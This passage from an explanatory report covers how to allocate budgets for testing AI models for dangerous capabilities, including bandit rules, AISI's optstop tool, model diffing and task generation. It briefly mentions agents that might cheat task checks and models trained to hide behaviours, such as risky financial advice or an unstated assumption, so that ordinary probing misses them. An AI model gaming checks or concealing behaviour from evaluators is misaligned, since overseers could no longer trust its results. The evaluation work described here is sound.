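Here **s** lists the scores of the tested capabilities, **K** holds the covariances between them (how closely their scores should move together), and **k** holds their covariances with the untested capability. With only one tested capability, the formulas reduce to *m* + *r*(*s* − *m*) and *v*(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. The prediction depends largely on the tested score when *r* is close to 1 and stays near the average when *r* is close to 0.

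The researchers compared two rules for choosing the next test. One picks the capability with the most uncertain prediction. The other picks the capability whose test would most reduce uncertainty across all the untested ones.

### One round with invented scores

In this example, seven topics lie along a line, and the correlation between two topics at distance *d* is e^(−*d*²/2). The correlation is 0.61 for topics one unit apart and 0.14 for topics two units apart. Before testing, the evaluator expects an average score of 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The model has scored 90% on linear equations and 60% on coordinate geometry, and these scores are assumed to be exact.

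| Topic | Position | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Fall in total variance if tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear equations | 0 | 90% (tested) | 0 | None |
| Inequalities | 1 | 75% | 11.9 | 203 |
| Coordinate geometry | 2 | 60% (tested) | 0 | None |
| Circles | 3.2 | 64% | 17.4 | 939 |
| Triangles | 3.5 | 66% | 18.9 | 1,004 |
| Polygons | 3.8 | 67% | 19.6 | 944 |
| Knot theory | 10 | 70% | 20.0 | 400 |

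The rule based on the most uncertain prediction picks knot theory, which is far from all the other topics, so testing it would reveal almost nothing about them. The rule based on total uncertainty picks triangles, because the result would also improve the predictions for circles and polygons.

Suppose the evaluator tests triangles and the model scores 80%, above the predicted 66%. The predictions then rise to 76% for circles, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and 82% for polygons, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The prediction for knot theory is as uncertain as before, so under either rule the evaluator tests knot theory next.

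### Results in mathematics

Afkanpour and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to create 8,529 tasks covering 78 capabilities in 10 areas of mathematics. They tested several models on every task, which gave them true scores to check the predictions against. For each model, they set aside half the capabilities for this check, then started with two tested capabilities from the other half and added one at a time.

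For o3-mini, the prediction error fell in a similar way under both rules, though the researchers show the fall only as a curve and do not state its size. The rule based on total uncertainty reduced the reported uncertainty faster, but this is weak evidence in its favour. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, uncertainty depends on which points the evaluator has tested and not on the scores, so a rule designed to reduce it will usually do so even if the predictions are poor. In discussing their results, the researchers do not compare either rule with choosing capabilities at random.

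The potential saving is clear. Testing 20 of the 78 capabilities would take about 2,200 trials instead of 8,529. What remains uncertain is how accurate the other 58 predictions would be, because capabilities with similar descriptions can have very different scores. These are o3-mini's scores on six topics in algebra:

| Topic | Score |
|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | 97% |
| Symmetric polynomials | 96% |
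| Polynomial factorisation | 94% |
| Complex algebra | 57% |
| Functional equations | 55% |
| Exponential and logarithmic equations | 50% |

If the true score for polygons in the invented example were 50%, the prediction of 82% would be wrong by almost six standard deviations. The method might still never test polygons, because its estimated uncertainty for that prediction would already be low. Evaluators can guard against this by testing a few capabilities with low estimated uncertainty.

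Some of the unusual scores may reflect faulty tests. All five models in the detailed results scored 100% on four kinds of logic and proof task, so those tasks were either too easy or marked too generously. The small model o1-mini scored 1% on symmetric polynomials, where the generally weaker Llama 3.1 70B scored 48%. The answer format could explain this gap, and the researchers found their software sometimes failed to read answers longer than one line.

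They also checked 180 problems and solutions by hand. Eight of the solutions were wrong. The automatic check caught seven of these, but it also rejected 14 correct solutions, so some good problems were lost. Many problems within a capability were also too alike, so a hundred of them tested less than a hundred varied problems would.

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to decide which tests are close together. Where earlier models have answered the same questions, its Gaussian process treats two questions as similar if those models tended to succeed on both or fail on both. The method came within 1% of the true score with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods. Like item response theory, it relies on the new model resembling older ones, so it groups models by their past results and gives no estimate if the new model's group contains fewer than three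 earlier models. An evaluator looking for unlisted capabilities could treat a missing estimate as a reason to investigate, since it means that the new model has an unusual pattern of results.

### Building on known mistakes

Adaptive task elicitation starts from a model's answers to an existing benchmark. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) give an exploring model these answers, marked right or wrong, along with the tested model's written reasoning. The exploring model suggests a reason for the mistakes, then writes new questions to test that explanation. Software keeps the questions that the tested model gets wrong, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by weakness, with a short description of each.

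The method produced hundreds of such descriptions across areas including law, forecasting and harassment. For example, o3-mini tended to accept a false claim if the prompt repeated it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked progress in quantum computing too closely to progress towards human-level AI.

The choice of explorer made a large difference here too. In the forecasting tests, the explorer looked for predictions that contradicted each other, and a higher score meant that it had found greater contradictions:

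| Subject | Llama 3.1 70B as explorer | DeepSeek-R1 as explorer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Access to the subject's reasoning helped the explorer write harder legal questions, but generally did not help with multiple-choice questions about false beliefs.

One run uses about a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens to produce around 50 questions. At $10 per million tokens, a run costs about $10, or 20 cents a question. Brown and colleagues note that questions written by leading experts can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each. They acknowledge that their generated questions are noisier than those in standard benchmarks.

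A list of weaknesses helps a company avoid relying on a model for work it does badly, but it does not reveal dangerous abilities. To look for those, evaluators could instead keep questions that the new model answers correctly and every earlier model gets wrong. The search would still be restricted to the field of the existing benchmark, so one that starts from legal questions will not discover an ability in cryptography.

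### Longer tasks for agents

Most of these methods use tasks the subject can answer in a single reply. Agentic tasks are much harder to generate, because the exploring model has to build a working environment, make sure the task is possible and write a check that an agent can't cheat.

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do this for at least some kinds of work. The system starts from benchmark tasks that the agent has failed and builds new versions of them. It accepts a version only if a known solution passes the check and doing nothing fails it. A separate agent also looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked answers.

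The system then tests why the agent failed. For example, if an agent analyses a spreadsheet but never saves the report, the system writes new tasks that also require a saved file but use different data or tools. If there are at least three such tasks and the same mistake recurs in two-thirds or more of them, the system attributes the failure to the agent's general behaviour. If the mistake never recurs, the system attributes it to the original task.

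The researchers tested 22 combinations of models and scaffolds, including recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, in 347 generated environments. They collected 1,244 failures and reduced them to 536 descriptions. Human reviewers accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and correctly rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. In one group of failures, agents planned the necessary action but never took it.

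This helps evaluators distinguish a lack of ability from a fault that better elicitation could fix. For example, an agent that completes the analysis but doesn't save the file may be close to succeeding. Evaluators could check a surprising success the same way, by writing three or more related tasks and seeing whether the agent succeeds again.

A cheaper alternative is to have a model simulate the environment. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the instructions, invented the tools and made up each tool's output as the test went on. It could also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Without enough guidance, it sometimes invented implausibly convenient tools or obviously fake results. That study looked at how models tend to behave. Simulation is less suitable for testing what they can do, because a simulated cyberattack works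 whenever the simulating model writes that it worked, even if the attack would fail on a real computer.

### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

Evaluators who already know an older model well can look for what has changed in a new one, most simply by giving both the same archive of tasks. Lu and colleagues did something similar with two unrelated models, running the 1,330 task families from the GPT-4o search on the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Llama did far worse than GPT-4o on tasks with many steps, but the gap was narrower in creative writing.

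A comparison based on one trial per task would produce many false differences. Suppose an old model and a new model each have a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks. The new model would succeed where the old one failed on about 50 tasks by luck. An evaluator could instead run five trials per task with each model and flag only the tasks that the new model solves at least three times and the old model never solves. This rule would flag about three of the 200 tasks by luck. If the success rate on some other task were zero for the old model and 60% for the new one, the rule would flag that task 68% of the time.

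Model diffing looks for differences between models without deciding beforehand what they might be, whereas a fixed archive of tasks can reveal only differences on those tasks. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. An AI model described how each pair of replies differed, software grouped similar differences, and the AI model summarised each group as a general claim. The researchers then tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

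An automated search found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The share of replies with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The same method also identified a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice, although the model gave harmful advice in response to only 3.4% of the new prompts.

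The method missed a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the model never stated this assumption in its replies. It could miss a hidden capability in the same way, since people rarely ask a model to attack a computer or design an experiment in ordinary conversation. Evaluators would need to choose more demanding prompts. Even then, as Kempf and colleagues point out, their measures assess only the differences the method finds, not how many it misses.

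With more access, evaluators can compare models without relying on their replies. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compares how well two models predict each word of the same text, then finds the kinds of passage on which one does better. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a tool that breaks the models' internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable ideas, then separates the features both models share from those only one has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) gives the full method. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature to see whether the model's replies change as expected.

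In two Chinese models, the tool found a feature that controlled pro-government censorship and propaganda. The researchers repeated one of the comparisons five times and found the feature every time. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features, and few of them may matter. If an evaluator spent ten minutes on each of 3,000 features, the review would take 500 hours and cost $75,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour.

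The main examples were also tendencies, such as censorship and refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, rather than new abilities. When Anthropic published the work in March 2026, the researchers had tried the tool only on small open models. Outside evaluators often cannot see inside a developer's newest model, so for now the shared archive is a more practical way for them to compare capabilities.

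### What human experts add

Automated search costs far less per question than open-ended probing by experts, but someone has to review the results. At $150 an hour, a week of an expert's time costs $6,000, enough for 60,000 automatically generated tasks at 10 cents each. If the search flagged 2% of those tasks as surprising and an expert spent five minutes on each flagged task, the review would take 100 hours and cost $15,000, more than the search itself.

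Experts also have material that a scientist model lacks. Piper's test of whether a model can identify an author needed unpublished writing by a real person, which a scientist model that writes all its own tasks could not have supplied. It might have proposed the same test with famous passages, but the subject model could have recognised those from its training data.

The search by Lu and colleagues would have had little chance of finding the attack on HAWK either, because the model it tested had no software tools and answered each task in one reply. An expert who sees a promising but incomplete idea can ask the model to continue, give it a tool or allow it another day. Experts can also judge whether a result matters, whereas an automated search may rate an unusual poem and an unusual route to a dangerous chemical as equally new.

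People have blind spots too. A virologist mostly asks about virology, and a team under time pressure tends to repeat tests that worked on the last model. Experts can also try only a few ideas a week. None of the studies described here gave experts and an automated search the same model and budget, so nobody knows which would find more important capabilities. Lu and colleagues recommend using their method to supplement existing tests.

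An evaluator can divide the work according to these strengths. Two exploring models from different developers could build a large archive of tasks, which the evaluator would run on both the new model and its predecessor. Software could rank the tasks by how much the new model had improved, putting those that a program can check at the top. Experts would start with the largest gains, discard the faulty tasks and push the model further on the rest. When an expert finds something unexpected, an exploring model can write variations to test whether the ability is general or limited to one lucky example. The evaluator still has to decide how much of the budget to set aside for exploration.

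## Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

A test is worth running only if its result could change what somebody does. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore ties an evaluation's design to the decision it will inform. If a developer will add safeguards regardless of the result, the evaluator should spend the money on testing another capability.

### The value of a result

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a result instead of before it, minus the cost of the test:

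value of information = expected loss if you decide now − expected loss if you decide after the result − cost of the test

For example, suppose safeguards would cost a developer $1 million in engineering and lost legitimate use, and would prevent a $10 million loss if the model has a certain capability. The developer should add them if the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 10%. A test for the capability has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

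| Chance of the capability before testing | Best decision without a test | Expected loss without a test | Expected loss with a test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | No safeguards | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 5% | No safeguards | $500,000 | $190,000 | $310,000 |
| 10% | Either | $1 million | $280,000 | $720,000 |
| 60% | Safeguards | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

If the starting chance of the capability is 5%, the test raises a flag 14% of the time, and the developer then pays for safeguards. It misses the capability 0.5% of the time, which adds $50,000 to the expected loss. If the starting chance is 0.5%, a flag would raise it to only about 4%, and the developer would still not add safeguards. If it is 60%, a reassuring result would leave a 14% chance, and the developer would add safeguards anyway. This test is useful only when the starting chance is between about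 1% and 50%, and it is most valuable when the developer is undecided about adding safeguards.

The earlier rule for deep tests, *p* × *L* > *C*, is a simpler version that assumes a perfect test and free safeguards. A test that is worthless alone can still be useful as part of a sequence. At 0.5%, for example, a flag could justify running a more accurate test even though it couldn't justify safeguards.

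### Which capability gets the next trial

Suppose an evaluator has run 25 trials on each of two capabilities. The model scored 20% on the first and about 55% on the second, and the capability threshold for both is 60%. The standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 8 points for the 20% score and about 10 points for the 55% score. The 20% score is 5 standard errors below the threshold, while the 55% score is only about 0.5 below. More trials could easily move the 55% score above the threshold but are very unlikely to do so for the 20% score, so the evaluator should run them on the second capability.

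This reasoning holds only if the evaluator elicited both capabilities properly. A standard error measures random variation between trials, so it doesn't account for a broken tool or a token limit that was too small.

Statisticians study this as the thresholding bandit problem. A bandit problem is one in which somebody repeatedly chooses among several options and learns about an option only by trying it. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) introduced a simple method called APT, which gives the next trial to the capability with the lowest value of:

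√*n* × (|score − threshold| + *ε*)

Here *n* is the number of trials so far and *ε* is the margin of error the evaluator can accept. With *ε* at zero, the values in the example are 2.0 for the low score and 0.25 for the high one. If both scores stayed the same, the capability at 55% would receive every trial until it had 1,600, or about 500 with *ε* at 5 points.

It is usually better to decide in advance that a score within a few points of the threshold counts as having reached it. Otherwise, an evaluator could spend the whole budget on a capability that lies almost exactly on the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, it takes about 400 trials to put a score of 55% two standard errors below it, and about 2,400 to do the same for a score of 58%.

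### Getting a precise average

An evaluator who wants one accurate score for a whole benchmark needs a different rule. If a benchmark has *N* tasks of equal weight, and task *i* gets *n*ᵢ trials whose results have standard deviation *σ*ᵢ, then:

variance of the average = (1/*N*²) × Σ *σ*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ

One more trial on task *i* reduces its term by about *σ*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ². If a trial costs *c*ᵢ, the reduction per dollar is *σ*ᵢ²/(*n*ᵢ²*c*ᵢ). The budget is best spent when this figure is the same for every task, which gives:

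*n*ᵢ proportional to *σ*ᵢ/√*c*ᵢ

When every trial costs the same, this is Neyman allocation. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) derives the version for unequal costs, applied to database queries. When groups differ in size, evaluators also multiply by each group's size, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains.

Suppose a benchmark has two equally weighted halves. The model passes 50% of trials on the short tasks, which cost $1 each, and 90% on the long tasks, which cost $9. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the rule gives five short trials for every long one. With a budget of $1,400, that means 500 short trials and 100 long ones, and the benchmark score has a standard error of 1.9 points. Spending the same money on 140 trials of each kind gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Reaching the first plan's precision with equal numbers of trials would cost about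 73% more.

Evaluators don't know the standard deviations beforehand. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need a theory of capability, proposes running a few trials of every question, estimating how much the results vary, and dividing the rest of the budget accordingly. But if the model fails a pass/fail question in all of, say, three initial trials, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so that question would get no more trials.

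In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fix this by combining each task's early results with the pattern across the whole benchmark. The estimated variation then never falls to zero, and every task gets at least one more trial. They tested the method on six Qwen models and 1,418 problems in mathematics, science and programming, using 1,024 recorded answers from each model to each problem.

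The method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with 8 trials per task and 33.6% with 64, compared with giving every task the same number of trials. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have reduced it by about 60%. The method lost much of that possible gain while learning which tasks varied most. It did slightly worse than equal allocation on one of the 107 combinations of model and benchmark.

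When dividing a testing budget among groups of questions, knowing how much results vary within each group matters more than knowing the group's size. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), rules based only on group size reduced squared error by about 9% compared with uniform sampling, while a rule using an estimate of variation that took little compute reduced it by about 16%.

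### Finding the best of several

Companies often want to know which model or prompt is best and don't need an accurate score for the others. The bandit method UCB-E gives the next trial to the option with the highest value of:

average score + √(*a*/*n*)

The second term is a bonus for options with few trials, and *a* sets its size. With *a* = 1, an option that scores 80% after 100 trials has a value of 0.90, while one that scores 60% after four trials has a value of 1.10 and gets the next trial. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes an extension, UCB-E-LRF, that also predicts the missing results from patterns in the results so far.

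Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, use a method that takes account of costs. To find an option's Gittins index, imagine that you could stop testing it and accept a guaranteed score instead. The index is the lowest guaranteed score that would make you stop. If only one more batch of trials is possible, the index *G* satisfies:

expected value of max(*S* − *G*, 0) = *c*

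Here *S* is the option's estimated score after the batch, and *c* is the cost of the batch, converted into points of score. Suppose the current estimate is 60% and a batch costs the equivalent of one point. If the batch would typically move the estimate by 10 points, the index is about 69%, but if it would move it by only 2 points, the index is just under 60%. An option's index is higher when its estimated score is high, when that estimate is still uncertain, or when the option is cheap to test.

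The evaluator tests the option with the highest index, updates the estimate and repeats. Testing stops when the option with the highest index has already completed the benchmark. Xie and colleagues tried this method on recorded results from three benchmarks, with between 103 and 1,500 options each. The method usually found a good option with fewer trials or at lower cost than UCB-E or UCB-E-LRF. With the largest set of options, it could stop after about 1% of the full cost. The results depended on the evaluator's starting assumptions about the scores, which helped on hard subjects but could be wrong on easy ones.

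### How these rules can miss a rare danger

The rules above can give very different answers for the same list of capabilities. In this example, the model has had 25 trials on each of four capabilities. The threshold for the first three is a 60% success rate. The fourth is designing a weapon component, where even a 1% success rate would be serious.

| Capability | Score | Share of further trials under Neyman allocation | UCB-E value, with *a* = 1 | APT value, with *ε* = 0 |
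|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing scam messages | 96% | 18% | 1.16 | 1.80 |
| Attacking a network | About 55% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Troubleshooting an experiment | 20% | 37% | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Designing a weapon component | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.05 |

UCB-E would assign every further trial to scam messages for as long as the score stayed near 96%, even though the evaluator already knows that the model has passed that threshold. Simple Neyman allocation would assign no more trials to the weapon component, because all 25 trials failed and so showed no variation. But 25 failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 11%.

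APT would choose the weapon component because its score is so close to its threshold. If the model kept failing, APT would give that component about 600 more trials before returning to the network attack, about twice as many as needed for a good chance of detecting a 1% success rate. APT doesn't account for the size of the possible harm or the cost of each trial, so the evaluator has to allow for those separately.

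*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) includes the severity of harm in the rule for choosing which scenario to run next. The paper uses 824 recorded trials in which a GPT-4o agent handled 70 airline customer-service scenarios. It scores each scenario for how much a failure would matter, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a failed irreversible action. The method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario, draws one rate at random from each range, multiplies it by that scenario's severity score, and runs the scenario with the highest result. It also uses features known in advance, such as whether the scenario involves a payment.

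With 50 trials, the method found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. Ranking scenarios by severity times observed failure rate found 82%, so most of the gain didn't need the full method. Equal allocation reached 81% with 700 trials, because by then it had used most of the recorded trials.

The measure of success counts every failure, including repeated failures in the same scenario, so it rewards an evaluator for returning to a scenario already known to fail. In a search for dangerous capabilities, the first verified demonstration of a capability matters far more than the tenth. The method also used less than 3% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recordings, but those scenarios may still be unsafe. Each scenario had only about 12 recorded trials on average, and one that fails 5% of the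 time would show no failures in 12 trials more than half the time.

An evaluator searching for rare successes can instead estimate the chance that the next trial produces the first one. If the evaluator starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, that chance after *n* straight failures is 1/(*n* + 2). The next trial should go to the capability with the highest value of *L*/((*n* + 2) × *c*), where *L* is the possible loss and *c* is the cost of a trial. If one capability could do ten times as much harm as another and costs the same to test, the evaluator would run about 38 trials on the more harmful one for the first two on the other, assuming every trial fails. The starting assumption overestimates the chance of success on very hard tasks, but the rule still assigns some trials to capabilities that have shown no successes.

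### Cheap and expensive graders

Expert grading can cost more than running the model. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show how to combine it with a cheap AI grader. The AI grades every answer and an expert checks a random share of them. For each checked answer, the evaluator takes the difference between the two grades, divides it by the share checked, and adds the result to the AI's grade. The average is then correct in the long run even if the AI grader is biased. The best share to check is:

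share = √((*c*/*C*) × *E*/(*V* − *E*))

The AI grader costs *c* per answer and the expert costs *C*. *E* is the average squared difference between their grades, and *V* is the variance of the expert's grades. If *E* is at least *V* × *C*/(*C* + *c*), the expert should grade everything.

Suppose an expert charges $10 to grade an answer, AI grading costs 10 cents, the expert passes half the answers, and the two disagree on 10% of them. Then *V* is 0.25, *E* is 0.10, and the expert should check about 8% of the answers. This costs about half as much as using only expert grades to get the same precision.

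The saving disappears when successes are rare. If the expert would pass only 2% of answers, *V* is about 0.02. An AI grader that is right 98% of the time then adds nothing, because marking every answer as a failure would be just as accurate. For a rare and dangerous capability, the expert should check every success the AI grader reports and a sample of the failures.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a version that sends more answers to the expert when the AI grader is unsure. This version needed about 40% of the usual budget to estimate, with a typical error of 5 points, how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in chat comparisons. Both graders in that test were AI models, one small and one larger, and the researchers took the settings from similar comparisons. The gains were smaller when they had to learn the settings from 200 fully graded examples.

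### The UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool

These rules determine where the next trial goes, but evaluators can also save money by ending a test early. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that ends parts of an evaluation once further trials would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the tool, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the full method.

The tool tracks a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate given the results so far. It calculates an interval for each item from repeated trials, which it can use to skip that item's remaining trials. It also calculates one for each grouping, usually one model on one benchmark, from the results on all the items, which it can use to end the whole test. For items with few trials, a statistical model also uses results from the other items, while still allowing some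 items to be harder. Unlike adaptive item selection, the method doesn't require knowing each item's difficulty beforehand.

Sampling stops under either of two rules:

- **Precision.** The 97% credible interval is narrower than a limit set by the evaluator. A limit of 5 points means the estimate is precise to within about 2.5 points either way.
- **Stabilisation.** The interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to its recent widths and stops when the slope is close to zero and isn't becoming steeper.

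If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end. The tool makes it harder to stop early when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so with a 5-point limit, the actual interval must be narrower than 1 point. The slope must also be five times closer to zero.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten trials per item. Every test ran in full while the tool recorded where it would have stopped.

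| Scoring | Benchmarks and models | Planned trials saved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH with GPT-3.5 Turbo; GPQA Diamond and MMLU with GPT-4o | 59% to 84% | 0.6 points |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% to 92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous scores | WritingBench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% to 97% | 1.1 points |

The tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned trials, and the largest change in any score was 2.2 points out of 100. It saved most when scores were very high or very low, because results vary less there than in the middle. Continuous scores also gave more information per trial than pass-or-fail scores.

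These results are strong evidence that the tool can save money when an evaluator wants an average score on a public benchmark. They are weaker evidence about testing for dangerous capabilities. In the fastest case, the tool stopped after 54 trials, so it covered at most 54 of the 200 items. The average was accurate, but if the model had a rare skill that showed up on only one item, the test would probably have ended before reaching that item.

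None of the nine settings triggered the extra caution either, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of about 1%. Without the extra caution, testing stopped after 120 trials and the estimate was 2.7%, about four times the actual rate in that sample. With it, testing continued for 910 trials and the estimate was 0.8%. But that experiment applied the extra caution to any estimate below 10%. By default, the released tool applies it only below 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% would not trigger it. An evaluator looking for rare successes should raise the cut-off.

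The credible intervals can also be too narrow. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The items must be in random order, because a test that starts with easy items would stop with too high a score.

Early stopping remains largely untested on long agentic tasks. Evaluators usually have far fewer of these tasks, and most are scored pass or fail. With 20 tasks, five trials each and a success rate near 50%, a 97% interval would be roughly 20 points wide, so the 5-point rule would probably never apply. AISI expects that early stopping may save fewer trials when fewer are planned, but notes that skipping even a few can be worthwhile when each one is expensive. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, an average trial cost $10.80 and took 89 minutes, and models passed 6.4% of trials.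 An evaluator who runs 100 such trials in parallel to meet a deadline will have committed most of the money by the time the first results arrive.

Evaluators can adopt the tool gradually by applying it to a finished evaluation, then running it in the background without stopping anything, and switching on live stopping once they trust the results. The tool works with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software. Inspect's documentation, *Early Stopping*, suggests skipping an item's remaining trials once the model's answers have been consistently right or consistently wrong. This is sensible when estimating an average score, but risky for a dangerous task that the model might complete only occasionally.

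### Checking results without fooling yourself

Evaluators who check results repeatedly and stop when they see what they expected will be wrong more often than their stated error rate. If an ordinary test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, checking it after each of five equal batches raises the chance to about 14%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a method from clinical trials that requires stronger evidence at every check. With five checks, the difference has to reach about 2.4 standard errors instead of 1.96.

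Arviv and colleagues list several reasons to stop testing, including a sufficiently precise score, diminishing returns, and a score clearly above or below a threshold. For a dangerous capability, the threshold rule is usually the most useful because it relates directly to a decision. They also list futility, when a meaningful result looks unlikely. Stopping for futility can save money when comparing products, but it is the riskiest rule for a capability that appears in 1% of trials.

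In a test on recorded results from 206 models that process images and text, stopping once each score was precise to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the trials. In another test, measuring every model to within 2 points took 50% of the full budget. Dropping models as soon as they were clearly below 60 points reduced this to 30%.

Evaluators can also stop a single trial partway. *EarlyEval* predicts whether an agent will succeed from its steps so far, using reference answers and records of other agents' runs. This could save a lot on long tasks, but the prediction might be wrong for a new model that can recover from mistakes earlier models could not. For the most dangerous tasks, evaluators should run at least some apparently hopeless trials to the end.

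### A worked plan

This plan is for an outside evaluator with $100,000, ten working days, and a list of 40 capabilities to consider testing in one new model. Staff time costs $150 an hour, and a long agentic trial costs $10.80, the average on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. The budget shares are illustrative, since no study has measured which division finds the most dangerous capabilities.

| Part | Share | What it pays for | Reason | What would change the share |
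|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad screen | 20% | Short questions and five long trials for each capability, and 110 hours of staff time | A capability that nobody screens will probably get no deep test | More if the model is a large jump; less if recent results on a similar model are available |
| Deep tests | 50% | A second check on about seven flagged capabilities, then four deep tests | Only these can show whether a flag reflects a serious capability | More if the developer needs proof before acting; less if a flag is enough |
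| Unlisted capabilities | 15% | Two automated searches, a comparison with the previous model and 80 hours of expert review | The list reflects only the dangers that people have thought of | More if the developer will publish the weights or the model has an unusual pattern of scores |
| Reserve | 15% | One more deep test and about 390 long trials | The most important result may be one that nobody planned for | More if earlier tests produced surprises; less if the developer can delay the release |

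Most of the money for the broad screen pays people to fix broken tools, read failures and look for trials that ended at the token limit. The model charges are small. Asking 16 short questions three times for each capability costs less than $20 in total, and 200 long trials cost $2,160. About $1,300 is left for rerunning trials. Five long trials have an 83% chance of producing at least one success if the model succeeds 30% of the time, but only a 41% chance if it succeeds 10% of the time.

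With the strict cut-off from the earlier example, the screen would flag about seven capabilities. Checking each of them again in a different format, at $1,000 per capability, would leave about four for deep testing. Each deep test costs $10,740, which covers 300 long trials and 50 hours of expert work. Its tasks should cover several levels of difficulty, because a test that is good at detecting a moderate danger can be poor at detecting a severe one. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) represents a set of tests as a detection rate for each level of danger. An uplift study with forty participants would cost more than the whole budget, so this evaluator would have to rely on someone else's recent study.

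The evidence is weakest for the share of the budget spent searching for unlisted capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities after a system's release, and that current tests cannot rule out a particular harmful capability. This is a good reason to fund the search, but it doesn't show how much to spend. At the earlier price of 10 cents a task, two searches of 5,000 rounds cost about $1,000, although a newer explorer might cost more. Expert review costs $12,000, and the remaining $2,000 pays for running promising tasks on both models. Gaussian-process selection could help choose which topics to test further.

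The order of work matters because the deadline is fixed. The evaluator can use the previous model to build the archive of unlisted tasks before the new model arrives. The broad screen and the search then run in parallel on the first two days. Second checks and deep tests take days three to seven. On day eight, the evaluator decides how to use the reserve, which leaves two days to run the last trials and write the report.

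The evaluator should use the reserve to investigate any surprising results. If there are none, the evaluator should spend it on retesting the cleared capability that could cause the largest loss, using more tokens and a different scaffold. This also checks whether the broad screen is reliable. If the retest finds a serious capability that the screen missed, the evaluator should tell the developer that the other reassuring results may be wrong too.

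Testing of a capability can stop in three ways. If the score is clearly below the warning level and the failures look genuine, the evaluator records the capability as below that level under the conditions tested. If the score is clearly above the capability threshold, or an expert has verified a single success on a task where one is enough, the developer should act, and further trials are worthwhile only if they could change which safeguards it chooses. If time or money runs out first, the evaluator reports the capability as unresolved and gives the highest success rate consistent with the results, which is about 1% after 300 straight failures.
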